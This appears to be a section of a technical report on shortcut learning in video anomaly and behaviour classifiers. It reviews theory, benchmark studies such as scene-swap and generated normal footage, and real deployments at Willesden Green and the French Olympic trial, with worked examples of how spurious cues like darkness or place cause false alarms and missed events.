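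LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network that is given three inputs. The correct answer depends on whether the first two differ, so neither is useful alone. The third usually agrees with the correct answer and is useful immediately. They prove that the network learns the third input first, at an exponential rate, and that this suppresses learning of the true rule. If exceptions to the coincidence are rare enough, the network gets nearly all the examples that fit the coincidence right and nearly all the exceptions wrong. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would have learned the true rule if the third input were absent.

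In one of the simulations, exceptions made up 10% of the data, as in the night example, and the true rule remained heavily suppressed. With a large enough share of exceptions, some neurons learned the true rule later in training, while others kept the coincidence.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found a similar sequence with images of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. The network learned the colour quickly and only later came to rely mainly on the digit's shape. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on colour, which would be a problem for grainy night footage if the result carries over. Training on smaller batches of images reduced that reliance, and Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why it should. But small batches don't guarantee that a network will stop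 relying on a coincidence. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained in batches, though large ones, and still relied mainly on the coincidence.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, ask how much influence the shortcut keeps once training has finished. They divide the training data into groups and work out how much weight a linear network ends up giving to the features typical of each group. In the simplest case, if every group's average lies at distance 1 from zero in its own direction, the weight is

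$$w = \frac{\pi}{V + \pi}$$

where π is the group's share of the training data and *V* is the average spread within the groups. In the night example, night-time fights make up 45% of the clips and daytime fights 5%. If *V* is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the features of night-time fights count for about six times as much. If the clips within each group were nearly identical, with a *V* of 0.01, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.83, and the smaller group would hardly suffer. Surveillance clips vary enormously in angle, distance and weather, which makes the first case the more realistic one.

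Lim and colleagues also found that the imbalance can persist despite a common countermeasure, limiting the network's confidence on easy examples. In photographs, the features a network learned fastest tended to lie in the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result under its own simplifying assumptions, that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones early in training.

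The theory is fairly consistent that a network relies more on the coincidence than on the behaviour early in training, but much less settled on whether it later comes to rely on the behaviour as much. That seems to depend on how many exceptions to the coincidence the training data contains, how varied the data is and how the engineers train the network. None of these proofs covers a full-sized video classifier.

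### What pretrained features bring with them

Most behaviour classifiers learn from a pretrained model's features, so they can use only the information those features contain. If the features represent lighting clearly but distinguish poorly between a shove and a hug, a motion cue that is right 85% of the time may be the best one available, however much footage of fights the engineers collect.

Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, found a pattern consistent with this in two scorers whose pretrained model had learned human actions from Kinetics. Both did well on assault and burglary, which involve vigorous human movement, but poorly on arson and vandalism, where the movements are subtle, and on explosions, which need not involve people.

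*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data to measure how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. No single layer was responsible. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones by losing the core feature. Engineers who build on a pretrained model inherit any shortcuts that its early layers encode.

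Some newer systems borrow even their notion of what is normal. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from five major conferences in 2024 and 2025. In 16 of them, the system took this notion from a large language model instead of learning it only from the training footage. Such models learn from huge collections of images and text that nobody has sorted into "fighting" and "normal". One might hope that so much variety would cancel out the coincidences.

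*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identified 124 coincidences that misled vision-language models in ordinary questions about pictures. Models answered that someone carrying ski poles on a walk was skiing, and that someone standing near a lake was wet. In one case closer to surveillance, they answered that one person was kicking another because their legs were close together. None of the 15 models tested answered more than 37.9% of the questions about the original pictures correctly, while random guessing would have scored 40.7%.

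That figure exaggerates the problem, because Yang and colleagues built the test from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. They also generated new pictures containing the same misleading cues, and kept a cue only if removing it raised accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. The other 12 models weren't used in that selection, yet they too did far worse on the new pictures than on ordinary questions. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 50% on the new pictures and 85% on ordinary questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the results do show that broad training doesn't remove shortcuts by itself.

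### When the model picks its own evidence

In the night example, every clip was short enough that its label applied to the whole clip. Multiple-instance learning adds a difficulty, because the model also has to infer which part of a recording the label refers to.

Suppose that in the 32-segment shop-door recording, a passing car's headlights flood the picture in the fifth segment and the fight is in the fifteenth. Before training, the scores are close to random, so the fifth segment might score 0.52 and the fifteenth 0.48.

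The headlights are the top segment, so training raises their score. In a simple version of the calculation, where the two segments share no features, their score rises from 0.52 to 0.64 in one step, then to 0.72 and 0.77. The fight's score stays at 0.48 because only the top segment affects training. The model uses the same weights for every recording, so headlights also score higher in other recordings, and may overtake the fight where they had been slightly behind.

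Training measures the error only on the top-scoring segment in each recording. Each step that raises that segment's score makes other segments less likely to overtake it. The model therefore trains on the segments it is already confident about and effectively discards the ambiguous ones. Lv and colleagues identify this loop as the source of the bias. Later methods use the top few segments or a run of consecutive ones, but Lv and colleagues argue that the bias remains because the model's output still determines which segments are used.

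Normal recordings work against the loop by limiting a cue's score. If headlights are the top segment in 90 anomalous recordings and 10 normal ones, their score settles at about 0.9, the same as for night in the other example. Recordings in which only the fight stands out also work against the loop, because the model can learn about fights from them. An early mistake is most likely to survive if its cue is common in anomalous recordings, rare in normal ones and easy to extract.

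In one video that Lv and colleagues examined, a model trained in the usual way gave a high score to smoke that appeared before an explosion. Such a model could raise a false alarm at a smoking chimney. In another video, two men vandalise a car one after the other. The model gave a high score only to the second man, who moved more vigorously, so it would have missed the first.

Their test scores also support this. On UCF-Crime, their standard model had an AUC of 80.7% over the whole test set, but only 60.6% on the videos that contain incidents. On a set of traffic videos, the figures were 89.1% and 56.5%, the second not far above chance. The model was much better at telling incident videos from ordinary ones than at finding the incident within a video, as one would expect if it had learned what tends to surround incidents.

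The low score was at least partly due to the training, because Lv and colleagues' method, which brings the ambiguous segments back into training, scored 68.7% on the same incident videos. Other factors could still explain part of the gap. Moments in the same video look alike, so they are harder to separate whatever the model has learned, and annotators disagree by several seconds about when incidents end.

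### Why the rule looks right to its developers

Developers test their classifiers on footage held out of training, but this footage usually shares the training footage's coincidences. In the night example, a test set of another 1,000 clips from the same source would again have 90% of its fights at night. The classifier in the table would score about 90%. A classifier that ignored the lighting and judged only the motion would score 85%, so a developer comparing the two scores would discard the motion classifier.

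*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. The term refers to the rule itself rather than the cue the rule relies on. By that definition, a good benchmark score can't rule out a shortcut.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" compares the problem to an experiment in which rats learned their way through a maze, apparently by noticing subtle differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, so the researchers investigated and found that the rats weren't using their eyes at all. The researchers had reason to be suspicious only because the apparent explanation was so implausible.

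The rule "night means fight" gives a developer no reason for suspicion, because most people expect more trouble at night, as did the control room operators whom Norris and Armstrong observed. Anyone who found a classifier relying on a website's logo in the corner of the picture would call it a fault, but the same person may take high scores for dark streets as a sign that it has learned something about crime. Its false alarms also look reasonable when a developer reviews them, since each one shows the sort of place where something might have happened.

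Annotators may also associate fighting with night. If they label an ambiguous scuffle "fighting" at night and "normal" at noon, a rule that treats night as a sign of fighting will match the labels even more closely, in both the training and test data.

### When place is part of the definition

This report has so far treated the place and the lighting as distractions from the behaviour. Some researchers object that for many kinds of alarm the place is part of what makes the behaviour abnormal, and that a classifier which ignores it is wrong.

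Running and long jumping are normal on a beach but can be alarming on a street or road, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Unveiling Context-Related Anomalies*. Many methods reduce people to moving skeletons, which removes the background and with it most visual shortcuts, but also leaves the method unable to tell the beach from the street. Chen and colleagues also criticise methods that rely on appearance for working in familiar scenes but failing in new ones. Their own system separates the person from the scene and then learns which combinations are normal.

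Cao, Lu and colleagues, in *A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*, measured how much information about the scene can help a model detect anomalies. They filmed 43 places on a university campus, where the same act could be normal in one place and abnormal in another. A left turn, for instance, was an anomaly only where signs prohibited it. Giving their model a picture of the empty scene as an extra input raised its AUC from 65.8% to 68.2%. They also rearranged part of ShanghaiTech so that cycling was normal in some scenes and abnormal in others, and the picture raised the AUC there from 70.4% to 82.7%.

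The gain of 12.3 points comes from a dataset designed to make place matter, so the gain of 2.4 points on the more varied campus footage is probably closer to what an operator could expect. But even the smaller gain shows that removing the background can throw away information needed to define the anomaly.

Mumcu and colleagues argue that because a surveillance camera usually watches one place, "normal" should mean normal for that place. A parked car may be legal on one stretch of a street and illegal a few metres further on. None of the 46 papers they surveyed modelled what is normal at each location within a scene. In their view, training on general categories such as fighting and burglary has turned anomaly detection into action recognition.

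Three systems that need no training of their own had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85 on UCF-Crime. On StreetScene, which is footage of a single street with anomalies such as jaywalking and illegal parking, their AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. Two systems that had learned from normal footage of that street reached 0.67.

A fourth general system, VERA, scored 0.86 on UCF-Crime and 0.00 on StreetScene. The zero is misleading because VERA marked every frame as normal, and a constant answer ranks no frame above any other, which by the usual convention gives an AUC of 0.5. The comparison shows that a system can't work out local rules from general knowledge of crime. It doesn't show that general systems use place wrongly, since most of them were run without any indication that this street had parking rules, and the two specialists were not especially accurate either.

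Mumcu and colleagues acknowledge that general models don't need retraining for every camera and can detect common incidents such as fights and falls. Another objection to learning what is normal in one place is that, as Sultani and colleagues argue, nobody can collect every kind of normal behaviour.

One can test whether a cue belongs to the definition by changing only that cue and asking whether the person who answers the alarm would want a different result. Two people exchanging punches in a car park need a response, but the same punches in a boxing ring don't, so the ring belongs to the definition. Darkness doesn't belong, because the punches need the same response at night as in daylight.

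The hard cases are cues that predict the behaviour in real life but aren't part of its definition. Suppose nine in ten fights on one street happen at night. Li and colleagues list several definitions of a shortcut in the literature, and two of them disagree about whether darkness is one. Under the first, a cue is a shortcut if its connection with the label isn't causal. Darkness is therefore a shortcut, because it doesn't turn an act into a fight. Under the second, a cue is a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Darkness is then acceptable as long as the camera stays on that street and people's habits don't change.

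Ignoring such cues can make a classifier less accurate. Hermann and colleagues point out that when the shortcut and the core feature are correlated, even an ideal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree. Yang and colleagues describe the cues in their collection as unreliable but not necessarily irrelevant. When they retrained one model to resist these cues, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 percentage points.

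Using these cues also harms some people more than others, and a lower error rate doesn't show whether that is acceptable. On the street where nine fights in ten happen at night, relying on darkness may reduce the total number of errors, but the system misses the people attacked at noon. By the same reasoning, a classifier could treat a hood as evidence of theft wherever hoods and recorded thefts go together, and everyone who wears one would then attract more false alarms.

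Place can be too coarse a cue even when it is part of the definition. In one of Mumcu and colleagues' examples, a fight in the ring is part of the match, but a fight in the audience is an emergency. Both happen in the same hall and on the same camera, so a classifier that has learned "boxing hall means normal" will miss the fight in the audience.

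## False alarms and missed events on new footage

The rule "night means fight" was right for 90% of the training clips. Suppose engineers connect the classifier to a new camera that records 10,000 clips, 10 of which show fights. Half of the fights and half of the ordinary clips fall at night, so night no longer predicts a fight.

The classifier flags all 5,000 night clips, but only five of them show fights, so the other 4,995 are false alarms. It flags no daylight clips, so it misses the five fights in them. Both kinds of error come from the same rule, which is now right for only 50% of clips.

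A classifier can raise thousands of false alarms without having learned a spurious rule. The motion cue from the same example is right for 85% of clips, by day and by night. Used alone on the new camera, it would wrongly flag 15% of the 9,990 normal clips, or about 1,500, and miss one or two fights. Only about one alarm in 180 would be for a real fight. Because fights are so rare, even a classifier that detects the behaviour itself will overwhelm its operators with false alarms if it is only fairly accurate.

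The motion classifier makes the same share of errors by day as by night. The classifier that uses the night rule raises all its false alarms at night and misses fights only by day. An operator can see that the false alarms come at night by sorting the alarms by time of day, but someone has to find the fights that raised no alarm to see that they all happened by day.

Changing the threshold doesn't cure the problem. The classifier that combined both cues scored calm night clips at 0.61 and daytime clips with fight-like motion at only 0.39. On the new camera, the average results would be:

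| Classifier | Threshold | False alarms | Night fights missed | Day fights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and motion | 0.7 | 749 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Night and motion | 0.5 | 4,995 | 0 | 5 |
| Night and motion | 0.3 | 5,744 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Motion only | 0.5 | 1,499 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An operator tired of false alarms will probably raise the threshold to 0.7, which removes 85% of them, but the system will still miss every daytime fight. To catch those fights, the operator would have to lower the threshold below 0.39, and the classifier would again flag every night clip.

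### When the place gives away the label

ShanghaiTech, the campus dataset, contains both normal and abnormal footage from each of its 13 scenes. Liu and colleagues used this footage to create a coincidence like the one in the hypothetical night example. They trained a model called PEL on normal videos from scenes 1 to 6 and abnormal videos from scenes 7 to 10, so the model could fit every training label just by recognising the scene.

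On scenes 11 to 13, which were new to the model and included both normal and abnormal videos, it had an AUC of 94.55% and a false alarm rate of 0.38% at a threshold of 0.5. A second test used the training scenes but reversed which kind of video came from each, with abnormal videos from scenes 1 to 6 and normal ones from scenes 7 to 10. The AUC fell to 16.35%, and the false alarm rate rose to 44.10%.

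That AUC is far below chance. A normal frame scored higher than an abnormal one in about 84% of pairs, which is hard to explain unless the model had learned to recognise the places. It must also have learned something about behaviour, because it did so well on the new scenes. In familiar scenes, the place seems to have affected the scores more than the behaviour did, much as darkness affects them more than motion in the night example.

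Liu and colleagues tried only one model, on one campus, with a coincidence that had no exceptions, and real training sets are less extreme. But their first test resembles the usual benchmarks, which is worrying because a model tested only in new places has little chance to misapply what it learned about the places in its training footage. If a training video shows a van exploding at a petrol station, for example, the test set is unlikely to show the same van filling up there and driving away.

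### Ordinary behaviour where an incident took place

A model trained on hundreds of places might rely less on any one of them. To test this, researchers would need ordinary footage from the places where the UCF-Crime incidents happened. They can't go back and film it, so Liu and colleagues generated it. From incident videos in the training sets of UCF-Crime and MSAD, they chose single frames that showed the place but not the incident. They then wrote prompts for a video generator to continue each frame as an ordinary scene.

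In one of these hard normal videos, a cleaner walks around where the original showed an explosion. In another, a corgi comes into a room that was on fire in the original. Liu and colleagues checked the results, regenerated poor ones and ended up with 100 videos based on UCF-Crime (UCF-HN) and 67 based on MSAD (MSAD-HN). Each lasts 10 to 16 seconds.

Nothing in these videos should raise an alarm. The table gives the share of normal footage that each model flagged at a threshold of 0.5. All the models learned from video-level labels except the last two versions of UR-DMU.

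| Model | UCF-Crime test set | UCF-HN | MSAD test set | MSAD-HN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100% | – | – |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% | 5.0% | 23.6% |
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% | 7.7% | 86.6% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% | 56.5% | 100% |
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 70.0% |
| UR-DMU, one moment marked per incident | 1.6% | 21.9% | – | – |
| UR-DMU, full timings | 0.5% | 13.6% | – | – |

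The false alarm rate rose in every case, by 42 percentage points on average. The standard test was also a poor guide to which model would do best. PEL had a lower false alarm rate on UCF-Crime than the ordinary version of UR-DMU, but it flagged three times as much of UCF-HN as that model did.

Some of the rise may come from the videos being artificial. Liu and colleagues found that their videos resemble real surveillance footage more closely than UBnormal does, but UBnormal consists of 3D animations, so this is a weak comparison. A better check would be to generate videos in the same way from *normal* training videos. If the models flagged those just as often, the cause would be the generator rather than the place. Liu and colleagues report no such check, so the percentages don't show how much each model relies on the scene. CLIP-TSA flagged every frame even at a threshold of 0.8, which looks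 more like a reaction to something all the generated videos share than recognition of a hundred separate places.

The three versions of UR-DMU are better evidence that the labels matter, because they share a network design and were tested on the same generated videos. At a threshold of 0.8, the version trained on video-level labels flagged 17.1% of UCF-HN. The version trained with one moment also marked in each incident flagged 12.9%, and the one trained with full timings flagged none. Timings label footage of the street before a fight as normal, so one would expect them to weaken a model's reliance on the street. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the version with one marked moment did slightly worse than the one with only video-level labels.

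### Acted and real theft in the same shop

Test footage can also mislead if the people in it are acting. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) introduced RetailS, a dataset from six indoor cameras in an American shop. The training set covers ten days of ordinary shopping, about 20 million frames. For testing, researchers acted out 898 thefts in front of 15 shelves, and the shop's security team supplied 53 real thefts from two years of recordings. Software then reduced everyone in the footage to a moving skeleton of 17 points.

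The models learned only from normal footage, so their errors can't come from a rule learned from the label "theft". They do show how much a test with actors can flatter a system. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Acted thefts | Real thefts |
|---|---|---|
| STG-NF | 87.24% | 63.22% |
| SPARTA | 74.93% | 58.23% |
| TSGAD | 51.99% | 62.16% |

The two models that could detect acted theft did much worse on real theft. TSGAD did better on real theft, but it was close to guessing on acted theft. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the cameras, the layout and the shoppers' behaviour. Their breakdowns make it unlikely that the drop is explained simply by where thieves hid things or which cameras filmed them. Real thieves most often hid things in their trousers, while the actors used five methods about equally, but STG-NF scored between 86% and 88% on each of the five. Real thefts were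 also concentrated near three of the cameras, but STG-NF scored at least 76% on acted thefts at those three, even when it had trained on only one camera at a time.

The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the two-year span of the real recordings, the small number of real cases and the acting itself. Actors don't need to hide the movement from the staff, which probably explains a good part of the gap, though nobody has tested this.

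More footage of ordinary shopping made little difference. Yao and colleagues also trained the models on PoseLift, a smaller dataset from *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025). Rashvand and colleagues built it from a shop's recordings, including 43 videos of real theft. RetailS has about 370 times as many normal training frames as PoseLift, but training on it instead raised STG-NF's AUC on real thefts only from 61.35% to 63.22%. Rashvand and colleagues used real recordings because acted ones have weaknesses. In one earlier dataset of 900 videos, for example, all the thieves are boys and there is a single camera angle.

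Results also varied by camera. When Yao and colleagues trained and tested STG-NF on one camera at a time, its AUC on acted thefts ranged from 70.68% on camera 6 to 83.46% on camera 4. For SPARTA, camera 4 was the worst of the six, at 71.99%, and camera 6 was the second best, at 78.24%. Performance on a given camera therefore depended on the model, and a shop that tests a system on one camera can't assume the result will hold on another. Yao and colleagues didn't publish the same breakdown for real thefts, which would have been too few to divide among six cameras.

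### A year of alerts at Willesden Green

Once a system is in use, its operators can see what it flagged but usually don't know what it missed. From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green Underground station. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes learned models combined with hand-written rules. The models recognised people, objects and postures. The project team and station staff decided which parts of the picture counted and set conditions, such as sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes.

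The system raised over 44,000 alerts, some of them during staged tests, and sent more than 19,000 to station supervisors. The supervisors acknowledged over 60% of these, and TfL reports that 1% were recorded as invalid.

That figure is a poor measure of false alarms. Supervisors used the system voluntarily, and it acknowledged alerts automatically if nobody responded within an hour. They could also mark an alert as valid but needing no action, such as when staff entered a restricted area. The system also raised 644 alerts for unfolded bicycles and e-scooters. TfL eventually stopped looking for these because the model couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter and raised so many false alerts. If even a third of the 644 were false, those false alerts alone would make up more than 1% of the alerts that supervisors received.

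TfL had also wanted to detect aggression but didn't have enough training data, so the designers themselves chose a shortcut, detecting raised arms, which often accompany aggression. The system can flag someone waving to a friend and will miss a man who threatens a passenger with his hands in his pockets. It issued 66 raised-arm alerts, including those from tests, in a year when the station reported no workplace violence. TfL didn't count how many were innocent gestures or how much aggression towards passengers went undetected. The shortcut did let staff who felt threatened call for help by raising their arms.

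The false alarms with the clearest known cause were among the more than 26,000 alerts for fare evasion, which included two people passing through a gate on one ticket. Alerts of this kind rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school, and TfL found that the model was flagging adults walking through with them. The team marked these alerts invalid and set the system to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. The model had detected what its designers asked for, so the fault was in their definition of fare evasion rather than in what the model had learned.

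The way TfL made its training footage may have taught the model a spurious rule. Staff acted out the behaviour at the station, and a police officer carried a machete and a handgun through it outside operating hours. If most of the weapons in the training footage appear in an empty station, emptiness could become a shortcut for recognising them, just as darkness did in the night example. TfL describes no test for this. There were only six weapon alerts and no reported incidents, so the counts can't show whether the model learned to recognise weapons or something else.

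### The French Olympic trial

Four French bodies tried similar software around the 2024 Olympics: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. They looked for situations such as intrusion, overcrowding and abandoned objects, and not for fighting or theft. The detectors were trained on images, but each operator set the zones and thresholds by hand. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), gives these counts:

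| Operator and situation | Alerts | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, overcrowding | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| RATP, abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, overcrowding | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The RATP figures cover the Olympics, the police figures cover the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures cover 56 days over six events. They aren't strictly comparable, because each operator used its own definition of a correct alert. Even correct alerts were seldom useful. RATP judged only 11 of its 1,222 correct intrusion alerts relevant to its operations. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene.

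Some errors have a cause that anyone can see in the picture. A person standing on a platform can appear to be on the track because, in a flat picture, their head and chest overlap the zone the operator drew over the track. This error comes from how the operator drew the zone, not from the training data.

Most of the other explanations are guesses based on what was in view. SNCF attributed 94 of its 168 false alarms for abandoned objects during the Olympics to station furniture, and 35 to reflections, puddles and other effects of the surroundings. The operators had adjusted their systems in fine weather, and when heavy rain came at the start of the Games, some cameras had to be switched off for a time. The software also mistook people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. It might have learned a spurious rule that treats stillness as a sign of abandonment,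 or it might just have been bad at recognising seated people. It was harder to tell which because the software didn't mark on the operator's screen what had triggered an alert.

Cannes also tested a firearm detector. At the festival, it raised false alarms for people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, and it missed guns that police officers wore close to the body. Both kinds of error would be expected if the detector had learned a spurious rule based on the position of the arm, or if the cameras were too high to show a gun clearly. At later events, with lower cameras and better settings, the detector did find soldiers' weapons, which favours the second explanation, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns.

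The evaluation is weakest on missed events. Counting them requires people to watch the same footage as the software. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for this to be done on a sample, but the operators rarely did it. SNCF later reviewed its incident reports and found no event that the software should have caught. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols in a closed area, and a later check confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day, but two patrols are a very small sample.

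Some operators chose settings that would raise fewer alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it had no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. Cannes raised its alert threshold after the festival, and staff called the improvement decisive. Raising the threshold also made the night classifier look better, though it still missed every daytime fight. Without a count of missed events, Cannes can't know whether its system is missing real events too.

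In February 2025, the French Senate's law committee found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. Clubic reports that the 2026 law that extended the trial also widened it to cover buildings and public places thought to be especially exposed, and the surrounding streets.

### When alarms return as labels

Staff who confirm or reject alarms are in effect labelling footage, and a supplier can train the next version of the software on their answers. This can weaken a spurious rule or strengthen it, depending on which footage goes back into training. Suppose engineers add footage from the new camera to the 1,000 clips that originally taught the night rule:

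| Footage added to the training set | Clips for which "night means fight" is right |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Confirmed alarms only | 90% |
| Confirmed and rejected alarms | 15% |
| Confirmed alarms, plus all unflagged clips as "normal" | 98% |

The rejected alarms are the most valuable part because they add 4,995 clips of quiet nights, which the original training set lacked. Once they are included, darkness no longer predicts a fight. Adding only the confirmed alarms provides five more night-time fights and changes almost nothing. The last option is the worst because it adds 5,000 daytime clips as "normal", including the five fights that the classifier missed, which strengthens the night rule in the retrained classifier.

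All this assumes that staff judge the alarms correctly. If they expect trouble at night, their labels will again reflect that expectation. Alarms that nobody answers can also be mislabelled. At Willesden Green, the system automatically acknowledged about 25,000 alerts, and an engineer who later treated "acknowledged" as "confirmed" would train the classifier on alerts that nobody had judged.

There is no sign that TfL did this. It had people watch several hours of recordings and note the fare evasion that the model had missed, then trained the model on those cases. The number of alerts then rose enormously. TfL considered the new alerts highly accurate but published no error count for them. The French software didn't learn from its alerts during the trial.

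The shoplifting study comes closest to a controlled test of such a loop, although no staff took part. Yao and colleagues used their models to score new footage from the shop, stored low-scoring footage as normal and retrained the models on it every day or half-day. A theft that a model missed could therefore become an example of normal shopping. To keep the loop stable, they set the threshold in advance and mixed known examples of theft into the incoming footage at a ratio of one to nine. Over ten days of footage, the retrained models beat the models that were not retrained in 91.6% of comparisons.

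Retraining a model on its own decisions doesn't necessarily make it worse, at least over ten days in one shop. But overall AUC can rise while the model keeps missing one kind of theft, and each missed case would further train the model to treat that kind of theft as normal. Testing for this would require checking whether the twentieth version still misses the thefts that the first version missed.

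## Testing for a suspected shortcut

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on darkness can test this by changing only the lighting. The classifier that combined night and motion in the earlier example scores a night-time fight at 0.98 and the same fight in daylight at 0.39. A calm scene at night still scores 0.61, so changing the behaviour has less effect than changing the lighting. The lighting changes the log-odds by 4.39 and the motion changes them by 3.47.

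This test was easy in the invented example, but nobody has footage of the same real fight at midnight and at noon. Researchers instead edit videos, film people in unlikely places, render artificial people, or compare existing recordings that differ in the suspected cue. The hard normal videos and the rearranged ShanghaiTech footage are also tests of this kind, with the place as the suspected cue.

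### Putting the person in another scene

The best-known editing test is action-swap, which Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022) introduced in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*. They applied it to models trained on the 400 everyday actions in the Kinetics dataset.

Chung and colleagues' software takes a video of one action, such as eating ice cream, and finds the pixels that belong to the person. It then picks a video of a different action at random, perhaps basketball, erases the players and fills the holes with an estimate of what was behind them. Finally, it pastes the person eating ice cream onto the empty court, frame by frame. The model under test has to name the action, and the researchers count how often it names the person's action and how often it names the action from the background video.

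One test ran 74 trained models of 14 designs on videos in which the person and the background suggested different actions. On average, the models named the person's action in 16.8% of the videos and the action that matched the background in 29.5%. Random guessing would give 0.25% for each, so the models used both cues but relied more on the background.

In the remaining 54% or so, the models named neither action. Perhaps the pasted figures simply look wrong, with ragged outlines and smeared walls, and confuse any model whatever it relies on. To check this, Chung and colleagues also pasted people onto backgrounds from other videos of the *same* action, where the editing is just as rough but the person and the place agree. They made two further versions, one with backgrounds from the five most similar categories and one with backgrounds from the 200 least similar. These are the results for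 one of the more accurate models, a large version of SlowFast:

| Footage | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.1% | – |
| Background from the same action | 69.6% | – |
| Background from a similar action | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Background from a random action | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Background from a very different action | 15.4% | 40.0% |

Editing the videos lowers this model's score by about 8 points, and the mismatch with a random background lowers it by another 51. The comparison with unedited footage is slightly inexact, because the edited set includes only videos in which the person fills between 5% and 50% of the picture. Even so, editing artefacts can't explain most of the fall.

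Chung and colleagues also removed either the people or the background from the picture. The models kept about 70% of their original accuracy when the people were erased, but accuracy fell to around 20% when only the people were left, on a plain grey field.

The 70% figure overstates the problem because the software treats anything a person is holding as background. A coffee mug therefore stays in the "empty" kitchen and disappears from the hand of the person drinking. In surveillance footage, a knife would also count as background, even though it is legitimate evidence of an armed attack. The surroundings themselves must account for a smaller share of the accuracy, but Chung and colleagues didn't measure how much smaller.

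Some training choices made a slight difference. Models of one simple design kept 69.4% of their accuracy on the empty scenes when trained on three frames per video, and 67.9% when trained on eight. Pretraining on a much larger video collection raised the share of one model's answers that matched the person from 19.5% to 25.3%, but the share that matched the background also rose, from 30.8% to 32.1%.

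### Newer models and mimed actions

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) applies the action-swap test to models that learned in quite different ways. Slow-Only is a conventional classifier trained on Kinetics. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned to match pictures with text. InternVL3 is a language model that accepts video, tested at two sizes, 8 billion and 78 billion parameters.

With all 400 actions to choose from, Slow-Only predicted the person's action in 11.7% of videos and the background's in 26.2%. The figures were 4.3% and 15.1% for CLIP and 4.1% and 20.0% for SigLIP2. To include InternVL3, Zhou and colleagues switched to five answer choices: the person's action, the background's action and three others picked at random. That makes the task much easier, so the figures below aren't comparable with the ones above.

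| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Correct on mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

Every model predicted the action suggested by the background more often than the one the person was performing. This is less surprising for CLIP and SigLIP2, because they take a single image and were given only the middle frame, which contains no motion.

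The larger InternVL3 chose the person's action more often than the smaller one did because it chose the three random answers less often (6% of the time, compared with about 11%). It chose the background's action, the plausible wrong answer, almost exactly as often as the smaller one. When Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames of each video, it chose the person's action more often and the background's less often. They tested only a handful of models, all from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

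Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the background. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time, whoever stood in front of the map. When it came from a video of ballet or clarinet playing, CLIP never predicted the background's action. Zhou and colleagues explain that people play the clarinet in many kinds of rooms, whereas a weather map appears in one kind of video. By that reasoning, if the training footage shows a petrol station forecourt or a shop till mainly during robberies, that background would be more likely to mislead the classifier than an ordinary pavement.

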